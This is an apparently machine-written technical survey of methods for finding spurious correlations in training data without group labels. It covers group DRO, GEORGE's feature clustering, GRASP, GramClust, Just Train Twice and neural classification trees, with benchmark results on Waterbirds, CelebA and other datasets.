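# Finding spurious correlations by clustering or splitting training data, and using the splits as groups

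## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A classifier that relies on one can score well on average but fail on most examples where the link doesn't hold. These examples are easy to find if someone has labelled the feature. Researchers have also developed ways to find them without feature labels, by clustering a trained network's internal representations, sorting the data according to the network's mistakes, or training a second model to split the data.

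The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images, and in 95% of each class the background matches the bird. Landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds, so most of the mismatched images show landbirds on water, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the counts for all four combinations of bird and background. The last column adds the score of a hypothetical rule that ignores the bird and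 answers "landbird" for land backgrounds and "waterbird" for water backgrounds.

| Bird and background | Training images | Share | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% correct |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% correct |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% correct |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% correct |

The background-only rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong. Real networks can behave almost the same way. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network for a single pass over the data, it reached 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst combination of bird and background. They weight the average by each combination's share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on data as skewed as the training set. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class stands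 on each background, so the background-only rule would score 50% there without the weighting.

Papers on Waterbirds do not all name the groups the same way. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) give the same group sizes as other papers but with the two birds exchanged, so the rarest images appear to be landbirds on water.

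### Average loss and worst-group loss

A spurious attribute, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In Waterbirds, it is the image background. A group is the set of examples that share one class label *y* and one value *a* of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds, with two bird classes and two backgrounds, has four groups. In a minority group, the attribute predicts the wrong label, as it does for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

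Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Nothing in this sum protects a small group. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of its terms, and a model can get all of them wrong at little cost. Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model *f* handles worst,

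$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \text{Acc}(f, \text{test examples in group } g),$$

and for the background-only rule it is zero.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, carries the same idea over to training. It first averages the loss within each group separately. If *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ) is the average over the training examples in group *g*, group DRO picks the parameters that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

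$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

If waterbirds on land have the highest loss, the objective depends only on those 56 images and not on the 3,498 landbirds on land. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and multiplies the update to the network by the weight of the example's group. The method therefore needs a group label for every training example, but none at test time.

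Group DRO also needs regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. A large network can memorize the whole training set, which brings every group's training loss near zero and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% after full training with default settings. On Waterbirds, with a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Large networks tend towards solutions that require them to memorize few examples, and a network that uses the background on Waterbirds has only 240 images left to memorize.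 It classifies those images correctly in training but fails on new images like them.

In the 2019 experiments on Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% and group DRO reached 91.4%, with settings tuned for each method. Later papers often treat the group DRO figure as the target for methods that work without group labels on the training data.

### Three more datasets

In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%). In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that an ERM network classified 47.2% of blond men correctly, compared with 89.1% of blond women and 99.3% of men with other hair. A minority group need not be small. Women who are not blond count as a minority group because the spurious correlation associates women with blond hair, yet they are the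 largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images. The network classified 95.1% of them correctly.

MNLI (also written MultiNLI) consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used negation, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. Of the pairs with one of these words, 76% are contradictions. But only about 7% of the 206,175 training pairs have one, so this shortcut applies to a far smaller share of the data than the backgrounds in Waterbirds do. The smallest of the six groups consists of the 1,521 entailments with a negation word. The gap in worst-group accuracy between the methods is also smaller than on Waterbirds, with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO in the tuned experiments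 of Sagawa and colleagues.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced CMNIST, a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits, in 2019 together with a training method called invariant risk minimization. They labelled each digit by whether it is below five, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads shapes perfectly can agree with the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label more often than that in the training data, but the relation reverses at test time. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, found that an ERM network trained on CMNIST behaves almost like a classifier that uses only colour. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the same name for a coloured MNIST with five classes.

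### Missing labels, and what can stand in for them

Waterbirds needed no separate annotation for its group labels, because each background was chosen when the dataset was made. In other datasets, someone has to add the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that grouping online comments by the people they mention requires annotators to check each comment for every demographic identity. Privacy concerns can also rule out group labels. Creager and colleagues add that even when a medical archive records the hospital, department and scanner for every image, it can be unclear which of these should define the groups.

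The hardest attribute to label is one that nobody has thought of. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of the lungs. Until someone noticed the markers, no amount of money spent on annotation would have produced the right labels. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the patterns that mislead a network may even be invisible to people.

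Discovery methods instead start from a reference model, usually a network trained with ERM on the same data, and use its reliance on the shortcut. In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) distinguish two signals that earlier work took from such a model: its hidden activations and its mistakes.

Hidden activations, or features, are the numbers that the network's last layer turns into a prediction for an image. If the network uses the background, its features must encode it, so images with the same background should tend to have similar features. GEORGE, a method from 2020, therefore clusters the features within each class. But the features of an ERM network usually encode the bird as well. LaBonte and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds by retraining only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, a technique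 called deep feature reweighting. Clustering may therefore divide the waterbirds by species or pose instead of by land and water background.

Mistakes are a more direct signal. A model that relies on the background misclassifies the images where the background misleads, so a list of its errors approximates the minority groups. But the list depends on how long the model has trained. After one pass over the data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, so nearly all of that group was on the list. After 300 passes, its worst-group training accuracy was 100%, and the list was empty. Errors can also have other causes, and Bao and Barzilay mention poor initialization and networks too weak to fit the data. Their method looks for failures of generalization instead. It trains one model to split the data so that a classifier trained on one part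 fails on the other.

### Labels for training and labels for model selection

Model selection is used to choose when to stop training the reference model and how strongly to regularize the final one. Researchers train many candidates with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. If "best" means highest worst-group accuracy, the validation data need group labels, so a method that uses no group labels in training can still depend on them for model selection.

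Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, depends heavily on group labels in the validation set. It trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that an early model got wrong. When they selected its settings by worst-group validation accuracy, it reached a worst-group test accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When they selected by average accuracy, which doesn't need group labels, it reached only 62.5% and 40.6%. Both scores are lower than the 72.6% and 47.2% they reported for plain ERM selected with group labels.

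Idrissi and colleagues ran a broader comparison on four datasets and concluded that group labels matter most for model selection and much less for training. Even group DRO, which uses group labels in training, fell from an average of 80.5% to 65.6% without group labels for model selection. ERM with group labels only for model selection averaged 73.5%.

Model selection also explains why published ERM baselines disagree so much. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 6.7% in the one-pass experiment, 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), and 85.5% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. They tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. With that much tuning, Just Train Twice scored 85.6%, almost the same as ERM. A gain over ERM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose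 their ERM model.

Group information can also enter through the make-up of the validation set, even if no one uses group labels. The standard Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. A model that relies on the background does badly on it, so even average accuracy penalizes the shortcut. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents a method that uses the validation set as reference data for training and for model selection. The method reaches 90.9% on Waterbirds with validation group labels and 89.3% without them, and the paper links the 89.3% to validation data that resemble the test data.

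A validation set drawn at random from skewed training data would not help in this way. The standard validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. The version in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) keeps the training skew and has only 13, so a single image changes the accuracy of that group by almost eight points. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the skew in their validation data and found that the scarcity of minority examples made model selection unreliable even with group labels.

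Papers differ in how openly they report their use of group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts its competitors by the supervision they need. Group DRO needs group labels for training, Just Train Twice needs them for validation, and GEORGE counts as unsupervised. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) instead selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This applies the same criterion to every method, but it does not show how well any of them would work for a user who has no group labels. When no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

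Model selection can work with few group labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size (119 images), Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, though this fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. But to label even 119 images by background, someone must already suspect that the background matters. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore object that tuning a discovery method on human group labels presupposes the information the method is meant to discover.

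## GEORGE: clustering a model's features within each class

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses ISIC, a public collection of skin images labelled benign or malignant, to show how a good overall score can hide worse performance on some images. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch. The paper scores models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the 2022 revision, an ERM network scored 0.957 overall. It scored 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to lesions that had needed a biopsy. The patches made about half of the benign images easy to classify, which raised the overall score. A clinic that chose one decision threshold from the overall curve would get worse results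 than it expected on the harder lesions.

Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses and the model performs much worse on some than on others. If a spurious attribute divides the class, the subclasses are groups. But the model can also do badly on a subclass that is rare or hard, even without a shortcut. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, covers both cases. It clusters an ERM network's features within each class and uses the clusters as the groups for group DRO.

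### Why a gap in accuracy leaves a trace in the features

Sohoni and colleagues begin with a model of how such data arise. Each example has hidden binary attributes *Z* = (*Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z<sub>k</sub>*), and each combination of values is a subclass. The attributes determine the distribution of a feature vector *V*, whose entries are Gaussian given the attributes. A fixed map *g* turns the features into the image *X*, and a function *h* turns the attributes into the class label *Y*:

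$$Z \sim p(Z), \qquad V \sim p(V \mid Z), \qquad X = g(V), \qquad Y = h(Z)$$

The label may not depend on every attribute. In Waterbirds, one attribute is the kind of bird and another is the background, and *h* uses only the kind of bird.

In this model, a classifier can do badly on a subclass for two reasons. The subclass may resemble another class so closely that no classifier could do well on it, which Sohoni and colleagues call inherent hardness. Or it may be too rare to have much effect on the average loss that ERM minimizes. They prove the second effect for a regularized linear classifier on data with two attributes, where each class has a rare subclass with share α. As α goes to zero, ERM's worst-subclass accuracy falls to zero as O(α), while group DRO's is 1 − O(α). Subclass labels can fix failures caused by rarity but not those caused by inherent hardness.

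Without labels, the method depends on the subclasses being visible in the network's features. Sohoni and colleagues argue that they must be, at least partly, whenever the error rates differ. The network's answer is a fixed function of the features, so two subclasses with identical feature distributions would have identical error rates. A short calculation makes this quantitative. Let *P* and *Q* be the feature distributions of two subclasses of one class, and let *R* be the region of feature space where the network answers wrongly. Then

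$$|P(R) - Q(R)| \;\le\; \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

The left side is the gap in error rates. The right side is the total variation distance (TV), which determines how well the best possible rule can tell the subclasses apart. Given equal numbers of both, that rule is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues' ERM network has accuracies for blond women and blond men that differ by 0.419, so some rule could use the network's features to tell the two apart at least 71% of the time.

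However, finding that rule might require the missing gender labels. A clustering algorithm looks for dense, separated regions, and two overlapping subclasses may not form such regions. The inequality also applies only to data on which the error rates differ. A network that has memorized its training set makes no errors there, so the argument guarantees nothing about the training features, which GEORGE clusters.

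Sohoni and colleagues also prove that GEORGE can work with no more data than group DRO with true subclass labels, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that each subclass is a distinct Gaussian in a feature space the algorithm can access. A NeurIPS reviewer of *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) asked how relevant this theory was in practice.

### The clustering procedure

The full procedure has five steps:

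1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. For each class separately, collect the activations of the network's penultimate layer and reduce them to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Cluster the reduced features with several values of *k*, the number of clusters, and keep the value with the best silhouette score.
4. Cluster again with a larger *k*, add the small clusters that step 3 missed, and filter out spurious ones.
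5. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The silhouette score measures how well each point fits its cluster. If *a* is a point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the point scores

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the point is in a compact, well-separated cluster, and a negative score means it would fit better in another cluster. GEORGE uses the average score over all points to choose *k* without subclass labels.

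Step 4 exists because Sohoni and colleagues saw that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. For k-means the reason lies in its objective, the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. Suppose a share *p* of a class of *n* examples is a minority whose features lie at distance *d* from the rest. Separating it lowers the sum by *np*(1 − *p*)*d*². Suppose also that the whole class varies along some unrelated direction, such as pose, with a normal distribution and standard deviation *s*. Cutting the class in half along that direction lowers the sum by *n*(2/π)*s*². With two clusters, separating the minority is the better choice only if

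$$\frac{d}{s} > \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\, p(1-p)}}$$

*d* has to exceed 3.7 standard deviations for a minority that makes up 5% of its class, as in Waterbirds, and 7.3 for one that makes up 1.2%. A larger *k* helps because once the clustering has made the larger splits, separating the minority becomes the best split left. But too large a *k* also produces arbitrary fragments with noisy accuracies, and the lowest of many noisy accuracies will be misleadingly low.

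The same NeurIPS reviewer called the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and could not tell how much the results depended on its details. The best-known results depended very little on those details. The appendix to *No Subclass Left Behind* reports that GEORGE used UMAP and over-clustering only for ISIC and a digit dataset. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it clustered a single number per example, the component of the activations perpendicular to the decision boundary. This number gives the example's side of the boundary and its distance from it, so clustering by it is close to sorting each class by loss.

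GEORGE also uses its clusters for model selection. It assigns each validation example to one of the training clusters and keeps the version of the network with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues report that they tuned GEORGE without group labels. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), Roburin, Corbière and colleagues object that GEORGE took its group DRO settings from the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, who had used true group labels to choose those settings.

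### Results on four datasets

The task in the fourth dataset, U-MNIST, is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five, with 95% of the eights removed. The scores below are from the 2022 revision of the paper. The last two columns show the share of ERM's worst-subclass error that each method removed. For ISIC, error is one minus AUROC.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, true labels | Error removed by GEORGE | Error removed with true labels |
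|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 35% | 75% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 30% | 48% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 22% | 82% |
| ISIC, biopsied lesions (AUROC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 | 1% | 0% |
| Average | | | | 22% | 51% |

GEORGE removed 22% of the worst-subclass error on average, and true labels removed 51%. The paper also reports a gain of "up to 22 points", which is the gain in accuracy on Waterbirds alone, from 60.7% to 83.3%. That gain depends on how the validation set is weighted. By default, Sohoni and colleagues weighted the validation images to match the skew of the training data. When they dropped the weighting, minority images counted for more, worst-cluster accuracy became a better guide for model selection, and GEORGE rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. The 60.7% is ERM selected by average accuracy on the same unweighted images. With true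 group labels for selection, ERM reached 68.8% and GEORGE 83.8%, a gap of 15 points. The 2020 proceedings version reports an average reduction of 23% and a largest gain of 14 points, so the figures cited for GEORGE vary.

On ISIC, even the true labels did not help. The biopsied lesions seem to be inherently hard to classify, which group DRO cannot change. GEORGE was still useful as a diagnostic. In 70% of runs, it found a cluster of patch-free benign images in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The dataset's patch labels did not capture this distinction. However, retraining lowered overall AUROC from 0.957 to 0.927.

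The clusters matched the minority groups only loosely. On Waterbirds, one cluster captured at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of its members. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so the cluster held roughly 270 waterbirds, about 51 of them on land. This is still useful to group DRO, because waterbirds on land make up a fifth of the cluster but only a twentieth of the class. For blond men in CelebA, the best cluster captured 88% of the group, and 14% of its members were blond men.

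Impure clusters also make worst-cluster accuracy higher than the true worst-group accuracy. For ERM on Waterbirds, worst-cluster accuracy was 76.8%, worst-group accuracy was 63.3% and overall accuracy was 97.3%. On CelebA, the three figures were 56.7%, 40.3% and 95.7%. A user without group labels would therefore see that the model had a problem, but would underestimate the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy by 40% on Waterbirds and 30% on CelebA. After GEORGE's retraining, worst-cluster accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.3% and worst-group accuracy was 76.2%. The proceedings version had reported a worst-cluster accuracy of 93.5%, which would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

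GEORGE did much better on CelebA when Sohoni and colleagues replaced the ERM features with embeddings from BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large dataset. The precision of the blond-male cluster rose from 14% to 93%, though its recall fell to 68%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true labels. So most of GEORGE's shortfall on CelebA came from the features it clustered. But BiT did worse than the ERM features on the other three datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues left open how to choose between them automatically.

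### Outliers and clustering by gradients

The main objection to GEORGE concerns outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted images. A waterbird wrongly labelled as a landbird has a high loss, just like a landbird on water that the network misclassifies. Training should give more weight to the misclassified image but exclude the mislabelled one. Group DRO could instead focus on a cluster of mislabelled images. Over-clustering increases this risk because it deliberately looks for small clusters.

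Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, proposed a method called GRASP in reply. It describes each example by the gradient of its loss, that is, by the change to the model's parameters that would fit the example better. For logistic regression with weights *w* and bias *b*, the gradient for an input *x* with label *y* (0 or 1) is

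$$f = \big(\sigma(w^\top x + b) - y\big)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where σ(·) is the predicted probability of class 1. The bracket in front is the prediction error. If the model gives a waterbird on water a probability of 0.98 of being a waterbird, its features shrink to a fiftieth of their size. If it gives a waterbird on land 0.1, they keep nine tenths. Correctly classified images therefore collapse towards zero whatever their species or pose, and misclassified ones stay spread out. Zeng and colleagues expect minority images to have similar gradients and so to form a cluster, while each outlier points in a direction of its own.

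To use this, GRASP needs a clustering method that can leave points out. DBSCAN starts a cluster from a point with at least *m* others within a distance ε and adds those points. It then repeats this from each added point that also has at least *m* others within ε. Points that no cluster reaches count as outliers. GRASP runs DBSCAN within each class, discards the outliers and trains with group DRO on the clusters. It measures distance by the angle between gradients after subtracting the class average. Like GEORGE, it chooses its clustering parameters by silhouette score.

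Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on clean and corrupted data. On Waterbirds, they flipped 2% of the class labels and blurred, recoloured or posterized another 3% of the images. On a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points, they flipped 5% of the labels. They also used COMPAS, a dataset on predicting reoffending, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, assuming that real data already contain outliers. They measured group recovery by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random one. The other columns give worst-group accuracy, and group labels were used for selection only in the last.

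| Dataset | GEORGE, Rand index | GRASP, Rand index | ERM | GEORGE | GRASP | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, clean | 0.60 | 0.69 | 66.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, damaged | 0.46 | 0.69 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds, clean | 0.28 | 0.75 | 60.8% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, damaged | 0.26 | 0.75 | 52.5% | – | – | 85.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.55 | 47.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
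| CivilComments | 0.14 | 0.26 | 46.6% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% |

GRASP recovered the true groups better than GEORGE on every dataset. Much of this came from clustering gradients, since DBSCAN on the ordinary features of Waterbirds had a Rand index of only 0.04. But better groups did not always give a better classifier. On clean Waterbirds, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was almost seven points higher than GRASP's, and EIIL, which infers groups by a different criterion, reached 69.2% with a Rand index of only 0.01. This is probably because large groups dominate the Rand index, which counts pairs of examples, whereas group DRO mainly needs the minority to be concentrated in some cluster.

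The evidence on outliers is weaker than the table suggests. The two dashes replace scores that Zeng and colleagues report, 59.0% for GEORGE and 68.0% for GRASP. Those scores and their average accuracies are identical to the CivilComments entries, which looks like a copying error. Only the synthetic data gives a usable before-and-after comparison of the two classifiers. All the worst-group scores there are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group has only 15 test examples. If so, GRASP's lead on the damaged version amounts to three examples. On Waterbirds, damage lowered GEORGE's recovery score only from 0.28 to 0.26. Zeng and colleagues have a sound argument that outliers can mislead a method like GEORGE, but they did not establish how often this happens on real images.

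Unlike GEORGE, GRASP also cannot show subgroups among correctly classified examples, because those examples collapse together. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Later changes to the method

Roburin and colleagues' GramClust also clusters the data and then trains with group DRO, but it clusters images by style. It briefly trains a network by ERM, then computes a Gram matrix for each image. This matrix records how strongly each pair of the network's feature channels responds together, summed over all positions in the image, so it keeps texture and colour but discards where things are. GramClust runs k-means on the matrices across the whole dataset, rather than within each class, and then combines the clusters with the class labels to form groups.

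GramClust, with models selected using the groups it discovered, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA. Roburin and colleagues list GEORGE at 76.2% and 53.7%. The Waterbirds comparison may overstate GramClust's advantage, because GEORGE scored 76.2% with the weighted validation set but 83.3% without the weighting. The gain on CelebA is much larger than any such effect. On COCO-on-Places, where objects appear on several kinds of misleading background, GramClust did little better than ERM when the test backgrounds were random (73.2% against 71.9%), while group DRO with true labels reached 79.0%.

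GEORGE's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still infer groups and then train on them. Some no longer use a single round of clustering. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses neural classification trees that divide the data repeatedly during training, starting with one node per class and doubling the number of nodes each round.

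## Just Train Twice and neural classification trees: splitting by training errors

GEORGE needs a clustering algorithm and a way to choose the number of clusters. Splitting by errors needs only a briefly trained network, and the training examples it misclassifies are treated as the minority. Just Train Twice (2021) splits the data this way once. Neural classification trees (June 2026) split it repeatedly and keep the splits in the final model.

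### Just Train Twice

The method of Liu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for *T* epochs (passes over the data), few enough that it cannot memorize the training set.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new network on this set by ERM.

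On Waterbirds, the method worked well when *T* was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, is less vulnerable to memorization because it uses errors on held-out data.

Early errors are informative because networks tend to learn easy shortcuts first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of images. Networks trained to recognize the digit were 50.3% accurate on test images whose colour was unrelated to the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. Networks trained to recognize the colour were 99.97% accurate, so the same correlation did no harm. A correlation misleads a network only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. In the digit task, the loss on images that fit the shortcut quickly fell to near zero,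 while the loss on the others rose at first and fell only later.

Nam and colleagues used this to train a deliberately biased network alongside the one they wanted. The biased network minimizes (1 − *p<sup>q</sup>*)/*q*, where *p* is its probability for the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by *p<sup>q</sup>*, so examples the network already gets right count for more, which strengthens the shortcut. The second network weights each example by *L<sub>B</sub>*/(*L<sub>B</sub>* + *L<sub>D</sub>*), where *L<sub>B</sub>* is the biased network's loss on it and *L<sub>D</sub>* is its own. For example, an image with *L<sub>B</sub>* = 3 and *L<sub>D</sub>* = 1 gets a weight of 0.75. When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy on the balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4%.

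Just Train Twice replaced the paired training with a single fixed list of errors. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, averaged over four datasets. But most of the errors on its list did not come from minority groups. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group is in the Waterbirds error set, and these figures, combined with the group sizes, imply that the set has about 257 images. The last column shows the effect of repeating each of these images 50 times.

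| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the error set | Images after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 2,500 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 27% | 3,500 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% | 7,700 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 2% | 3,700 |

Over half of the errors are waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same effect in networks trained on imbalanced classes. Early in training, the networks assigned almost everything to the larger class, and training accuracy on the smaller class dropped to 0% before it recovered. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women, for whom the gender shortcut gives the right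 answer, and only 9% are blond men.

The Waterbirds error set is still useful. After the upweighting in the table, the background alone predicts the label for about two thirds of the images, down from 95%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they matter too. Replacing every image in the full set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images. Kumar likewise argues that recall matters more than precision. His method uses a different signal and flags about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run.

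If many examples are in the error set because their class is rare, balancing the classes should give much of the same benefit without training a first network, and Idrissi and colleagues found that it did. With group labels for model selection, class balancing by reweighting averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy over four datasets, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ERM. Without those labels, Just Train Twice lost 19.7 points and class balancing lost 13.1. Researchers now use Just Train Twice mainly as a baseline.

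### How many of the errors are minority examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, the paper that introduced neural classification trees, derives the share of minority examples in an error set by Bayes' rule. Let ρ be the share of training examples for which the shortcut gives the right label, and let ε be the rate at which the network's predictions depart from the shortcut. The derivation assumes two classes and the same ε in every group. On a majority example, a departure is an error, so the error rate is ε. On a minority example, only a departure gives the right answer, so the error rate is 1 − ε. Then

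$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho) + \varepsilon\rho}$$

Take 1,000 training images with ρ = 95%, which gives 950 majority and 50 minority images:

| Departure rate ε | Majority errors | Minority errors | Minority share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
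| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

The share falls quickly because the majority is so large. Raising ε from 2% to 20% removes only nine minority errors but adds 171 majority errors. The share is one half when ε equals 1 − ρ, so the stronger the correlation, the more closely the network must follow the shortcut for minority examples to make up most of the errors. If ρ is 99.5%, ε must be below 0.5%.

The paper uses the 2% case to illustrate Waterbirds, but its own network classified 18.6% of the worst test group correctly after the first brief round of training. If every group had that departure rate, minority images would make up only about 19% of the errors. The assumption of a single rate also fails for real networks. In the Just Train Twice error set, the error rate is 88% for waterbirds on land but 37% for landbirds on water, and 13% for waterbirds on water but 0.1% for landbirds on land.

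### From error sets to a tree

A neural classification tree starts with one node per class and trains for one to three epochs. Each training image then moves to one of two children of its node. Correctly classified images go to the easy child and misclassified ones to the hard child. On Waterbirds this gives four nodes: easy landbird, hard landbird, easy waterbird and hard waterbird. These become the labels for the next round, in which the network learns to tell all four apart. If image *i* has node number ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the update is

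$$\ell_i \leftarrow 2\,\ell_i + d_i$$

There are at most three rounds, and later rounds last up to 50 or 100 epochs. Each node has its own small classifier, or head, which takes its parent's features as input. The heads of hard nodes have an extra nonlinear layer. Every round can first train the new heads alone and then the whole network, with an additional loss term that preserves the parents' predictions. If a hard node has fewer than 20 training images, the method merges it with its easy sibling.

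At test time, all the final nodes, or leaves, score a new image in parallel. The highest score determines both the class and whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class. A user can therefore see which images the tree treats as exceptions, whereas Just Train Twice discards its error set after training.

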